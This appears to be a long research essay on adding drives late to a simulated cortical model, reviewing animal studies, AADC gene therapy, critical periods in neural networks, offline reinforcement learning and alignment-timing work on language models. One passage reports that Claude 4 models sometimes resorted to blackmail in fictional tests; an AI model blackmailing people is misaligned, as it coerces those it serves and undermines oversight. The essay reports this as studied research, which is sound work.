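Mice that lose their AgRP neurons as adults starve, but mice that lose them in their first days grow up eating almost normally. Luquet, Perez and colleagues showed this in *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice* (2005) using diphtheria toxin, which hardly affects ordinary mouse cells. They gave the AgRP neurons the human receptor for the toxin, so an injection could kill those cells at any age.

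Pups that received the toxin a day after birth lost about 85% of the cells. They grew up about 11% lighter than their littermates, but at nine weeks they ate just as much, both before and after a 12-hour fast. Adults with comparable losses were eating less than a fifth of their usual amount within a week of a single dose. They drank more water than before, which shows they could still reach a spout and lick it. The researchers could keep them alive by tube feeding.

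A few surviving neurons might have kept the pups alive, so Luquet and colleagues gave some of the animals the toxin again as adults. Five of seven survived a dose into the brain, and five of eight survived a dose into muscle. Other circuits had probably taken over the neurons' role. The researchers conclude that the neurons become essential between 8 and 45 days after birth. Cassidy and Tong (2017), in *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, point out that some of the neurons' fibres form only about a week after birth, so a pup may lose the cells before the rest of its brain depends on them.

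The experiment removed a drive signal and didn't add one, so it is weaker evidence for joint developmental training than it first appears. The adults' starvation may also have little to do with missing hunger. AgRP neurons inhibit other cells, including some in the brainstem that suppress appetite. Richard Palmiter, one of the 2005 researchers, and his colleagues later found that adult mice kept eating while their AgRP neurons died if a drug replaced this inhibition.

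A cortical model trained on recordings would be closer to the adult mouse than to the pup. The volunteers' hunger neurons influenced their cortex throughout their lives, so a model fitted to that cortex might behave strangely without that influence, perhaps in ways unrelated to food.

The pups' recovery also has limits. *The p75 neurotrophin receptor in AgRP neurons is necessary for homeostatic feeding* describes mice that lost the neurons as newborns and ate normally when food was always available. When food came only in the daytime, they could not increase their intake and, unlike normal mice, did not become active in anticipation of meals. Yoon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The mitigation of activity-based anorexia by obese adipose tissue transplant is abolished*, gave mice three hours of food a day and unlimited use of a running wheel, conditions under which mice lose weight dangerously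 fast. Fat transplanted from obese mice helped normal recipients keep their weight up, but did not help recipients that had lost their AgRP neurons in the first week of life. A jointly trained system might similarly do well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones.

The hormone leptin helps wire the hunger circuit in mice during a sensitive period early in life. Fat cells release leptin, which inhibits AgRP neurons and stimulates a neighbouring group that reduces appetite (Barrett, Mercer and Morgan, 2016, *Preclinical models for obesity research*). Mice that can't make leptin overeat and become very fat. In 2004 Sebastien Bouret, Shin Draper and Richard Simerly found that these mice also have unusually sparse fibres running from the hunger centre to the rest of the hypothalamus. Leptin injections restored the fibres when given in the first two weeks of life, but not in adulthood.

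Yet adults of the same strain eat less and become much slimmer when given leptin. The hormone arrives too late to build the fibres, but it still signals through the existing connections.

### Hormones that arrive early and late

Sex hormones have a similar double role. Endocrinologists say that they *organise* the brain's circuits early in life and *activate* them later. Maekawa and colleagues place the organising period in rats roughly between the eighteenth day of gestation and the fifth day after birth, when males have more testosterone than females. Females that received testosterone or oestradiol around this time showed less female sexual behaviour as adults. One nucleus near the front of the hypothalamus, whose function is unknown, is larger in males. It grew to male size in females that got testosterone early, but the same hormone did not change its size in adult rats.

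In birds, a hormone that arrives late can fail to produce a behaviour. Female quail never mount other birds, even after testosterone injections in adulthood. Female zebra finches don't normally sing, but they can if they receive hormones around hatching and testosterone again as adults. For these behaviours, giving the hormone only in adulthood is like adding a drive module whose output goes to a circuit that never formed.

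In mice, the circuit for a behaviour may be present before the behaviour appears. Tali Kimchi, Jennings Xu and Catherine Dulac (2007) found that females without a working vomeronasal organ, which detects pheromones, mounted other mice, thrust their hips and made the ultrasonic calls of courting males. Normal adult females began to do the same after the researchers removed the organ. Kimchi and colleagues concluded that the female brain contains a working circuit for male sexual behaviour, and that signals from the vomeronasal organ normally suppress it.

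In 2009 Kelly Martel and Michael Baum, working in another laboratory, failed to reproduce the result of the surgery. They reported that disrupting the organ in adult females didn't make them mount more, but that giving them testosterone did. Although the two groups disagree about what suppresses the circuit, both results imply that adult females have enough of it to produce mounting, which is hard to reconcile with a strict early window. If a new module had no effect, its builder would have reason to check whether something was suppressing it before concluding that the cortical model was too old.

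### Children who begin making dopamine late

The best human evidence comes from AADC deficiency, a rare inherited disease in which children lack a working form of the enzyme that carries out the last step in making dopamine and serotonin. Onuki, Ono and colleagues (2021), in *Dopaminergic restoration of prefrontal cortico-putaminal network in gene therapy*, put the number of patients worldwide at about 140. Most never learn to hold up their heads. They cry a great deal, sleep badly and have oculogyric crises, in which their eyes roll upwards for hours and the muscles of the face or body may cramp. Very few severely affected patients improve without treatment. Curry, Pearl and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacodynamics, Efficacy, and Safety of Intraputaminal Eladocagene Exuparvovec Administered to Pediatric Patients*, cite a group of 43 untreated patients, aged 2 to 19, with no recorded motor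 milestones.

Their brains have nevertheless grown the necessary connections. Pearson, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Gene therapy for aromatic L-amino acid decarboxylase deficiency by MR-guided direct delivery*, scanned seven patients before treatment and found a normal pattern of dopamine fibres in the striatum, although those fibres had carried almost no dopamine. Evidently, the connections between a drive circuit and its targets can form without the signal they will later carry.

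Surgeons treat the disease by infusing a harmless virus that carries the missing gene. Most trials have targeted the putamen, a part of the striatum involved in movement, whose cells then start to make dopamine. Pearson's team instead infused the midbrain, where the dopamine neurons have their cell bodies, so that the enzyme would travel along the neurons' existing fibres. US regulators approved the putamen treatment in November 2024, according to *Trends in the Engineering of Adeno-Associated Virus (AAV) for Precision Gene Delivery*.

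The treatment restores some dopamine and apparently little serotonin. *Long-term efficacy and safety of eladocagene exuparvovec in patients with AADC deficiency* (Tai, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that dopamine's main breakdown product in the fluid around the brain rose from about 7 to 30 nanomoles per litre, whereas Pearson and colleagues give 218 as the lower limit of normal. *Genetic therapies for movement disorders* reports an unexpected rise in serotonin in the first four patients, but the larger trials found no significant change in serotonin's breakdown product.

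Even this small amount made a large difference. The Tai report covers 26 children treated surgically between the ages of 1.7 and 8.5. None of them could hold up their heads before treatment. On a motor scale where a healthy three-year-old might score 400, their average rose from 10 to 81 after one year and 115 after two, and was about the same after five years. Three learned to walk without help. The girl who was youngest at treatment scored 60 for language at age five, close to a healthy three-year-old's score of 70.

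*Clinically meaningful improvements after gene therapy for aromatic L-amino acid decarboxylase deficiency* (Hwu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed 30 patients from the same series of trials. Within five years of treatment, an estimated 87% gained head control, 82% sat unassisted, 49% stood with support and 24% walked with assistance. Children who gained more in movement also tended to gain more in cognition and language.

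### Mood and motivation after treatment

Changes in mood came sooner than most changes in movement. François‐Heude, Poulen and colleagues (2023), in *Intraputaminal Gene Delivery in Two Patients with Aromatic L‐Amino Acid Decarboxylase Deficiency*, treated two children aged 10.7 and 11.4. Both had severe crying and sleep problems, which were gone a month after treatment. One child, who had never been able to laugh, was laughing by the sixth month and had a word for father after a year and a half.

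Before surgery, all seven children in Pearson's trial cried often or were irritable. About three to four weeks after surgery, as dopamine production began, their irritability and sleep got worse. Over the following weeks, both became better than they had been before surgery. In Tai's trials, 17 mothers filled in a questionnaire about their children's mood at the end of the study and, from memory, before treatment. They reported much more bad mood before treatment.

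Most of these ratings came from parents who had hoped for years for an effective treatment, and everyone knew who had received it. Relief from pain could also explain the ratings without any change in drives. In six of Pearson's seven patients, the oculogyric crises stopped completely within three months, and a child who no longer spends hours in painful cramps will probably cry less. None of the trials tested what the children wanted, how hard they would work for it or how quickly they learned from reward. The trials are therefore good evidence that a brain can use a late dopamine signal for movement, but only suggestive evidence about motivation.

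### Whether younger patients did better

Tai and colleagues found that younger children improved faster and more. When they considered age together with dose, immune response and the level of dopamine product before treatment, only age predicted the motor score a year later. They attribute this to the greater plasticity of younger brains.

The 2026 report by Curry and colleagues describes 13 children aged 16 months to almost 11 years. The two youngest did best by far, and the researchers suggest that younger children may respond more strongly. The pattern is less clear among the 12 children who reached week 48. The treatment's manufacturer funded the study and took part in the analysis.

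| Age at treatment (months) | Dopamine product before treatment (nanomoles per litre) | Highest milestone at week 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.7 | Walking backwards |
| 20 | 62.0 | Walking backwards |
| 27 | Under 2 | Sitting unassisted |
| 31 | Under 2 | Partial head control |
| 31 | Under 2 | Sitting with assistance |
| 33 | Under 2 | None |
| 33 | 2.1 | Partial head control |
| 46 | 6.0 | Sitting with assistance |
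| 51 | 72.8 | Sitting unassisted |
| 60 | 29.9 | Full head control |
| 70 | 3.3 | Sitting with assistance |
| 129 | 2.6 | Full head control |

After the two youngest children, outcomes show no obvious decline with age. Three children under three had achieved less than the child of almost 11. The two who learned to walk also had more dopamine before treatment than nearly all the others, so they may have had a milder form of the disease. The only other child with a comparable level, aged 51 months, could already sit with assistance before treatment and was one of the four who sat unassisted at the end. Age could still matter a great deal, but 12 children are too few to separate its effect from that of severity.

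The midbrain trial showed no obvious effect of age either. One of its most successful patients, treated at age eight, learned about 50 words and began to take steps on her own two and a half years later. (Another of the seven children died suddenly at home seven months after surgery, most likely from the underlying disease.) François‐Heude and colleagues also summarise a Japanese trial in which four patients over ten all learned to sit with support, and one walked with help.

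Older patients have other disadvantages besides less plasticity. *A position statement on the post gene-therapy rehabilitation* lists stiffened joints, a curved spine and displaced hips among the consequences of the disease, and a child who has lain still for eight years has had longer to develop them. Motor milestones also build on one another, so a late starter has more to catch up on. Curry and colleagues did not record how much physiotherapy each child got. Forty-eight weeks may also have been too short for some children to show progress. The child with no milestone at week 48 had gained full head control and could sit with assistance by day 626.

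No one could randomise the children by age, and there are no newborns for comparison because the surgery requires a sufficiently closed skull. A strict critical period for using dopamine seems unlikely, since patients over ten clearly benefited. A milder decline with age in how well the brain can use dopamine is quite plausible. The difference between reduced plasticity and physical disability matters to a builder, because a simulated body need not develop stiff joints before a drive is added.

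### What the receiving brain had adapted to

About a month after treatment, most patients develop dyskinesia, involuntary movements that last for weeks or months. This is probably because dopamine receptors became oversensitive during the years without dopamine, so a modest supply has too strong an effect. In Tai's trials, the movements tended to be worse and last longer in children over five. They nearly always subsided as the brain adjusted.

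So the children's brains could receive the late signal from the start, but they overreacted to it at first. If a builder had trained a cortical model to respond to very weak reward signals, or to none, they might need to introduce an attached module gradually for the same reason.

Some of the benefit seems to depend on where the new dopamine meets signals from the cortex. Onuki and colleagues followed eight patients aged 4 to 19 for two years after treatment. They mapped which parts of each putamen connected to which parts of the cortex, then measured where the enzyme had become active. After allowing for age, motor improvement correlated with the return of dopamine to areas linked to the prefrontal cortex, which contributes to planning and starting movements. The group was small and the finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that a builder should ask which cortical signals a late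 drive can influence, as well as how strong the drive is.

A cortical model based on healthy volunteers would have one large advantage over these children, because its cortex would have learned with dopamine all along. But the children had the advantage that their brains had evolved to use the signal they received, and the fibres to carry it already ran to the right places.

### Signals that worked when adults first received them

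A few people are born unable to make leptin and, like the mice, are hungry almost all the time. Julio Licinio and colleagues (2004) gave the hormone to three such adults for 18 months. Their average body mass index fell from 51 (extreme obesity) to 27 (slightly above the normal range). If people have an early sensitive period for leptin's effects on wiring, it had ended decades before these three were treated.

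Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues (2007) studied how leptin affects the value of food by scanning two leptin-deficient patients, aged 14 and 19, as they looked at pictures of food. Before treatment, the patients' nucleus accumbens responded more to foods they liked, whether or not they had just eaten. After a week of leptin, it did so only when they were hungry. The new signal had changed how the striatum responded to familiar foods without years of relearning. But both patients had felt hunger all their lives, so leptin corrected an existing drive rather than creating a new one.

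Pain is closer to a new drive. Some people never feel pain because they lack a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves need. Their bodies also produce extra opioids, which seem to contribute to the condition. In 2015 Michael Minett, John Wood and colleagues gave naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, to a 39-year-old woman born without the channel. Heat on her skin then hurt for the first time in her life. Her brain could evidently produce pain without having learned to in childhood. But she was only one patient, and the drug wears off quickly, so the experiment couldn't show whether she would have learned to protect herself, or how long she would have taken to change 39 years of careless habits.

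Signals that arrive late can also change the cortex. When mouse pups stray from the nest, they make ultrasonic distress calls, and a mother will find them and carry them back. Females that have never lived with pups mostly ignore the calls, and their auditory cortex responds weakly. Bianca Marlin, Robert Froemke and colleagues (2015) gave such females oxytocin, or made their own oxytocin neurons release it, while playing the calls. Over a few hours, their auditory cortex came to respond much more like a mother's. Oxytocin also helped females living with a mother and her pups start retrieving pups sooner. Once experienced, they could retrieve pups even when the researchers blocked oxytocin in the auditory cortex.

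In these adult mice, oxytocin acted as a state signal that retuned a sensory area to calls that had just become important. The cortex had to be plastic, and the calls had to accompany the oxytocin. The mice did not have to return to a juvenile state, although natural selection would have strongly favored keeping this particular change available to adults.

The rats that learned about salt before they needed it had normal dopamine, but learning where something is may not require dopamine. Cassidy and Tong describe mice that can't make dopamine on their own. These mice stop feeding a few weeks after birth, but grow normally if they receive L-dopa, which their brains convert to dopamine. Siobhan Robinson and colleagues (2005) trained such mice to find food in a T-shaped maze while they had no dopamine, using caffeine to get them moving. When the mice later received L-dopa, they went to the correct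 arm. They had learned where the food was, but needed dopamine to go after it efficiently. They had, however, had dopamine before the training, because L-dopa had kept them alive until then.

### Puberty as a planned late drive

Every healthy person goes through something like post hoc attachment. The hypothalamus briefly stimulates the production of sex hormones during infancy, then nearly stops doing so for about a decade. By the time it resumes, a child can read, recognise hundreds of faces and manage complicated friendships. Over the next few years, some of the people the child already knows become attractive in a way they weren't before. The new drive uses a model of other people that developed largely without it, so adolescents don't have to relearn what a face is.

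This is the best reason to doubt that drives must be fully active from the start. It's weaker evidence that any drive can be attached at any time, because development prepares for puberty long in advance. Hormones shape the relevant circuits around birth, and the drive grows over years, along with the body that will act on it.

Puberty also seems to have its own sensitive period. Kalynn Schulz, Cheryl Sisk and colleagues (2009) varied when male hamsters were exposed to testosterone. Exposure before or during adolescence improved their mating behaviour as adults, but the same exposure after adolescence did not, so even a drive that is meant to arrive late can be introduced too late.

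The timing of puberty depends partly on other drives. *Agouti‐related peptide neuronal silencing overcomes delayed puberty in neonatally underfed male mice* reports that when researchers silenced these neurons, which drive hunger, in male mice underfed as newborns, puberty was no longer late. Leptin-deficient adults also have underactive sex glands, and leptin corrected this in Licinio's three patients. An animal benefits from postponing reproduction until it has enough energy, and a builder might similarly hold back a demanding new drive until the system can satisfy its basic needs.

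Some people are born without the hypothalamic signal that starts puberty. Men with this condition who first receive testosterone in their twenties usually develop sexual desire. But some describe lasting difficulties with relationships, which may come from having looked like boys for years among men. If so, the testosterone was effective despite coming late, but these men had missed the experience their friends gained in the meantime.

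### Which windows would exist in software

A programmed drive module can compute hunger correctly on its first day, without having to develop. It would have a sensitive period like the one for leptin's fibres only if the builder grew a simulated hypothalamus and copied its developmental rules. The adult mice that starved without AgRP neurons are still a warning, because a cortical model can depend on a signal even if the module that supplies it never had to develop.

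A model of the cortex would lack the molecular brakes on plasticity unless its builder included them, but the effects of earlier sensitive periods would remain. A model of someone who had grown up with one eye closed would see badly through that eye, and making its connections more plastic would not correct this without the right visual experience. High plasticity can also overwrite old knowledge, which may be partly why sensitive periods end in brains. Artificial networks can develop sensitive periods too, even though they have no proteins to end them.

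The biological evidence is hardest to apply to the connections between module and cortex. A builder can add a connection at any time, whereas an adult brain often can't grow a long fibre to a precise target, which may have been a problem in some of the hamsters with grafted clocks. But the AADC patients already had fibres in the right places, and the cortical model would have none. The builder would have to decide where the connections went, and the module would have to learn what the incoming patterns meant, which could take a long time at any age.

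The fourth premise, taken literally, is therefore weak for a system whose plasticity the builder controls. But a system given a drive late would still lack the experience that the drive would have led it to seek earlier, as did the men who began puberty in their twenties. It could gain some of that experience quickly in simulation, where a body could practise walking to a new food source thousands of times overnight. But if the new drive were for friendship with real people, each friendship would still take as long as the people needed.

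## Artificial networks given a new objective after training

Poor input early in an artificial network's training can do lasting damage, much as closing one eye does in a kitten. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network to name the objects in small photographs. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. They later switched to sharp pictures and trained for another 160 epochs (passes through the whole training set), the same number they gave a network that had never seen a blurred picture. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network finally made up to three times the usual number of errors. A shorter period of blur did the most harm around epoch 30, when the network was learning fastest, and little or none once learning had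 levelled off.

Networks first trained on upside-down pictures, or with the names of the objects scrambled, soon caught up after the researchers corrected the fault. Even replacing every picture with random noise did less harm than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that this is because a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blur that they have no fine detail.

Replacing a drive seems more like scrambling image labels than blurring the images, because it changes the value of bread without changing how bread looks. This is mildly encouraging for adding drives after training. Blurring may be a better parallel for the quality of the recordings, since a model trained first on coarse brain scans might make poor use of more detailed recordings later.

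To see what had changed inside the networks, Achille and colleagues measured how much the output depended on the connections, using a quantity called Fisher information:

tr(F) = E[‖∇_w log p_w(y | x)‖²].

Here p_w(y | x) is the probability that a network with connection strengths w gives the name y to the picture x. The gradient ∇_w measures how much that probability responds to small changes in the connections, and E averages over pictures and names. The total rose steeply while the network was learning fast, then fell while accuracy was still slowly rising. The most important connections were normally in the middle layers, but after training on blurred pictures they were in the top layer. The network reorganised if sharp pictures arrived early, but the strength of each layer hardly changed if they arrived late.

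*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found similar critical periods in much simpler networks, whose layers only multiply and add. These periods depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data, and the researchers attribute them to competition between sources of input. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) offers a way to identify when such a period occurs in training.

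### Too much early practice

Programs that learn from reward can also overfit to their first experiences. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one version, they collected 100 steps of experience, updated the network 100,000 times on them, and then continued training as usual. Almost a million steps later, the robot's performance still hadn't recovered.

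A network can also lose the ability to learn from good experience. In another experiment, the researchers updated a network nine times for every step the robot took, and the network performed badly. When they gave its stored experience to a new network of the same design, the new network quickly came close to the best possible performance, so the experience had been sufficient to learn from.

The remedy was to reset the last few layers of the network to random values from time to time (or all the layers, if there were only about three) and keep the stored experience. On a set of simulated movement tasks, this raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but recovered quickly. Deleting the stored experience as well was very harmful. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that the stored experience works as a model of the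 world, so that a reset erases learned behavior without erasing this knowledge.

In principle, a builder could do much the same to a cortical model by going through a record of what the recorded people did, calculating what the new drive would have rewarded, and training a fresh set of values on the result. The record would have to include events and outcomes as well as brain activity. It would also be hard to know what to reset, because a brain has no last layer that holds its values, and the regions that carry them also carry other information. The reward never changed in Nikishin's experiments, so the resets helped programs get better at an old goal rather than adopt a new one.

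### Networks that gradually stop learning

A network can also become worse at learning new tasks after training on a long series of them. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues (2024) call this *loss of plasticity*, which is different from forgetting old tasks. They trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two others, and so on through 2,000 pairs. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% by the last, about what a simple linear network achieves. It stayed high when they continually reset a few of the least useful units.

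Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in networks trained on ordinary text. They trained models on eight languages in turn, starting with English, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle they taught a copy of the model Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its errors fell. The two smallest models, with 5 and 12 million parameters, began to learn more slowly right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters slowed only after the seventh. The largest, with 314 million, at first got more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese, but this improvement eventually reversed.

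Plasticity loss began later in larger models, but doubling a model's size would less than double the delay. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found plasticity loss when they mixed the languages throughout training, so abrupt changes are not the only cause.

The researchers found no single cause of plasticity loss. *FIRE* (2026) lists several warning signs from earlier work, including units that no longer respond to anything and connection strengths that grow without limit. Very large connection strengths can make each update relatively small, which is one reason *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) recommends raising the learning rate again. *FIRE* also describes methods that move a network partway back towards an earlier state. It notes that linear networks don't lose plasticity, although deep linear networks evidently have critical periods, so preventing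 plasticity loss may not prevent critical periods.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually, and suggested blending old tasks into new ones. A builder could introduce a drive gradually by increasing its strength over many days, which might also prevent the kind of overreaction seen in the AADC patients.

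However, adding one drive is a single change, while Dohare's networks went through thousands. The more realistic danger is that fitting the recordings takes so much training that the cortical model already learns slowly before the drive is added. The builder could check for this first by teaching a copy of the model something new, as the researchers did with Vietnamese.

### Old behaviour under the wrong reward

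A program can learn well from a new reward and still behave like the people or machines it learned from. This happens in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a program learns from a fixed record of someone else's situations, actions and rewards and can't try anything for itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) deliberately corrupted the rewards in such records by setting them all to zero, replacing them with random numbers, or reversing them so that good moves counted as bad.

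One record came from a simulated one-legged robot meant to hop forward quickly without falling over. Programs trained on the spoiled rewards often hopped better than whatever had produced the record or a program that copied it. They also stayed upright longer, though none of the spoiled rewards encouraged them to. A few outdid programs trained on the correct rewards. Li and colleagues trained around 16,000 programs and found similar results with several algorithms and many tasks, including some for robot arms.

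The explanation starts with caution. An offline program can't check what would happen if it did something that is missing from the record, so these algorithms assume the worst. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently cautious program approximately solves this problem:

maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0.

Here V_r̃(π) is the expected total spoiled reward of a policy π, and V_c(π) is its expected total cost, where each action that isn't in the record costs 1. If every reward is zero, the only objective left is to stay within the record. The program has to look ahead to do this, because an action in the record can lead to a situation outside it. The robot's record stopped whenever the robot fell, so a program that stayed within the record also avoided falling. Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*.

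The choice in the café shows how caution could override a new drive. Some algorithms subtract a penalty from an action's value, and the penalty shrinks with the number of times, n, that the action appears in the record. Suppose the penalty is 2/√n and the record contains 100 choices of company and one of a sweet. If company is worth 0.1 under the new drives and a sweet is worth 1, the program scores company at 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and the sweet at 1 − 2 = −1. It chooses company, even though the new drives make the sweet ten times as valuable. With 25 choices of a sweet in the record, the sweet would score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the program would choose it.

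The effect depends on the recordings. It is strongest when an expert made them, since acting like the expert is then the only way to stay within them. It is weaker when the recordings contain many ways of behaving, because the program needs the reward to choose between them. In recordings of a simulated running robot, which all lasted exactly 1,000 steps, surviving was not linked to running well, and programs trained on spoiled rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The effect also depends on the algorithm. Two provably cautious algorithms performed best, while another popular one failed almost completely on a two-legged walking task.

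Recordings of capable adults going about familiar lives would resemble an expert's record. A builder might well use a cautious algorithm with them, because a cortical model's predictions would be least reliable in situations that nobody had recorded. The system might then eat regular meals and visit friends while its drive module sent nothing but zeros, and the builder could take this for a successful attachment. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards on purpose to find out how much of the performance comes from the record. Their score is

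J* / max(J* − J_worst, 0),

where J* is the best possible performance and J_worst is the poorest result under the zero, random and reversed rewards. If the best possible performance is 100 and the poorest of the three results is 80, the score is 5. If the poorest is only 20, the score is 1.25, and the reward is doing much more of the work.

This kind of persistence is harder to remove than a stored preference, because the program may contain no trace of what the people in the record wanted, and a search for an old drive could find nothing. More varied recordings would help, as would letting the system practise in a simulation, where it could learn that unfamiliar actions are safe. Persistence might be useful if the builder had designed the new drive badly. But Li and colleagues also warn that when the record favours behaviour the user doesn't want, even the correct reward may fail to produce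 the right behaviour.

### Values added to language models early and late

Language models are the closest large-scale parallel to a cortical model with a drive added later. Developers first train them to predict text that people have written, then reward the behaviour they want. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced human preferences during the first stage, pretraining. In its most successful method, a program scores the training text and the model learns to predict text of a given score, so users can later request only high-scoring text. This reduced undesirable text up to tenfold and satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that the method generally beat four others, though one of them was better at resisting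 attempts to provoke toxic text and another did better on a programming test.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared models first trained on safety material at the start of pretraining, a fifth of the way through, or three-fifths of the way through. Under standard conditions, starting partway through produced the safest models. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers taught models to reflect on whether a response was safe. Models that learned this only after pretraining soon lost it when trained further, while models that learned it both during and after pretraining kept it better. The second group had also seen it in a much wider range of contexts, so timing may not be the only reason. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that early training complements later training, with little effect on general ability.

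A model can also revert to what it learned in pretraining in situations that later training did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. They concluded that safety training had consisted largely of ordinary chats, so when the models had to act on their own, they fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI. Further training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents also survived later training with rewards. This work shows that changes made after pretraining can spread widely, but the researchers did not test whether supplying the same documents from the start would work better or worse. In *Interpretability team priorities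 update*, however, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A cortical model might similarly follow a new drive in the simulated kitchen where it had practised but return to the recorded people's preferences in the street.

### A simulated fish with a drive from the start

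In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) come closest to joint developmental training with a brain to compare against. They wanted to reproduce a behavior of larval zebrafish. When researchers hold a fish's head still and show it moving stripes, the fish swims to keep its place, but its swimming doesn't change what it sees. It eventually gives up, then later tries again. Certain neurons in its brainstem signal that swimming has failed, and support cells called astrocytes add up those signals and eventually make the fish stop.

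The simulated fish has a jointed body, a visual system and networks that choose its movements. Its drive, called 3M-Progress, depends on two models of how the world responds to swimming. One comes from ordinary water and never changes, while the other keeps learning from the fish's present surroundings. Their disagreement at any moment is ε, and the reward is

r = |ε̂ − ε|,

where ε̂ is a running average of recent disagreement. The fish therefore gets a reward whenever the disagreement departs from its recent level in either direction, which encourages it to alternate between swimming and resting. A small penalty for effort makes resting worth trying. Ordinary curiosity rewards tend to fade as an agent learns, but this one doesn't, because the old model stays fixed.

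Within 10 million steps, the simulated fish was switching between activity and rest much as real fish do. Simulated fish given any of four other curiosity drives settled into constant swimming or constant rest. Keller and colleagues then matched each recorded cell in the real brains (about 130,000 neurons and as many astrocytes) to the one artificial unit with the most similar activity. The matched units captured nearly all of the activity that any model could be expected to explain, although the team had not trained the networks on brain recordings.

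This result is remarkable for a drive designed by hand, but it is narrower than "whole-brain" might suggest. The comparison used average activity around the moments when a fish gave up or started again. This activity is so uniform that one real fish's activity predicts another's almost perfectly, so a model needs to reproduce only a few patterns that many cells share. The drive's running average is also designed to add up failures over time, as the astrocytes do, so some resemblance is less surprising. The simulated fish had no need to find food or avoid predators.

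It's also not a pure case of joint training, because the simulated fish first learned the fixed model of ordinary water under a different reward, for swimming back to its place and then resting. The new drive used that model as its standard of comparison. In this small system, knowledge gained under one reward was useful to a later drive that the designers had built to read it.

The fish offers some hope that, in human-scale joint training, the right drive and body could produce brainlike activity without recordings from anyone who grew up with that drive. But Keller and colleagues could tell that they had succeeded because they had real zebrafish for comparison, and no brain would be available for comparison if the drive were one that no animal has.

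### Where a cortical model would differ

Most of these programs had one objective at a time. Human drives compete, and their strength changes over hours, so a network that adjusted once to a new reward could still fail to stop eating when it was full. The language models are no better a guide to changing drives, because their developers usually want a model's values to stay the same over time.

Achille's networks also began with random connections, and their only training before the blur was removed was a few dozen epochs on blurred images. A cortical model would begin as an approximation of an adult brain, with decades of learning already in it. Researchers don't know whether fitting the model to recordings would leave it more flexible than that brain, less flexible or about the same. Its plasticity would depend on how the builder trained it as well as on the age of the people recorded.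 Two models of the same person could predict the same recordings equally well and still learn from a new drive at different speeds.

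## Ways to attach the drives, and tests of the result

If the cortical model runs a body that has a battery and doesn't need water, the builder may want to replace thirst with a need to recharge. The system should go to a charging point when its battery is low as reliably as a thirsty person looks for water. The recorded people knew a lot that would help, since they had sockets at home and charged their phones, but none of them had ever had a body that ran on a battery.

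The builder's main choice is how much of the model to let learn. Four procedures cover the range, from the most post hoc to the most developmental. Researchers have tried related methods on much smaller systems, but nobody has tried any of these four on a human-scale cortical model, so the table and the recharge examples are analysis rather than experimental results.

| | Input substitution | Value replacement | Full relearning | Rearing |
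|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen parts | Everything | The cortical predictor | None | None |
| Learning parts | None | New values, and the module's reading of the cortex | The whole model | The whole model, from random connections |
| Signals from the module | Drive level | Drive level and reward | Drive level and reward | Drive level and reward |
| Signals to the module | None from the cortex | Cortical activity | Cortical activity | Cortical activity |
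| Recordings | People whose thirst researchers measured | People behaving in varied ways | The same, plus old situations to rehearse | People in situations the learner will also meet |
| Body and world | A battery, and a charger that works like a drink | A simulated home with chargers | A large simulated world | A whole simulated childhood |
| Fit it mainly secures | Signal fit | Signal fit and some value fit, with knowledge kept | Value fit | Signal and value fit |
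| Likeliest failure | Seeks water when the battery is low | Old habits outweigh new values | Human knowledge disappears | The recordings make little difference |

### Wiring the battery to the thirst input

Input substitution requires a network that was trained with a measure of thirst as one of its inputs, much as the mouse network of Wang and colleagues receives a measure of alertness. The builder disconnects that measure and connects a battery gauge in its place, scaled so that an empty battery counts as severe thirst. When the battery runs low, the system acts as if it were thirsty, for example by going to the kitchen and pouring a glass of water.

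The new gauge determines when the system looks for a drink, but the network still treats water as the remedy. The builder could make the charger look like a tap, or edit the simulated vision so that chargers look like glasses of water. Either change might be enough for a body that never leaves one simulated flat, but it would fail as soon as the system came across real water or had to tell someone what it needed.

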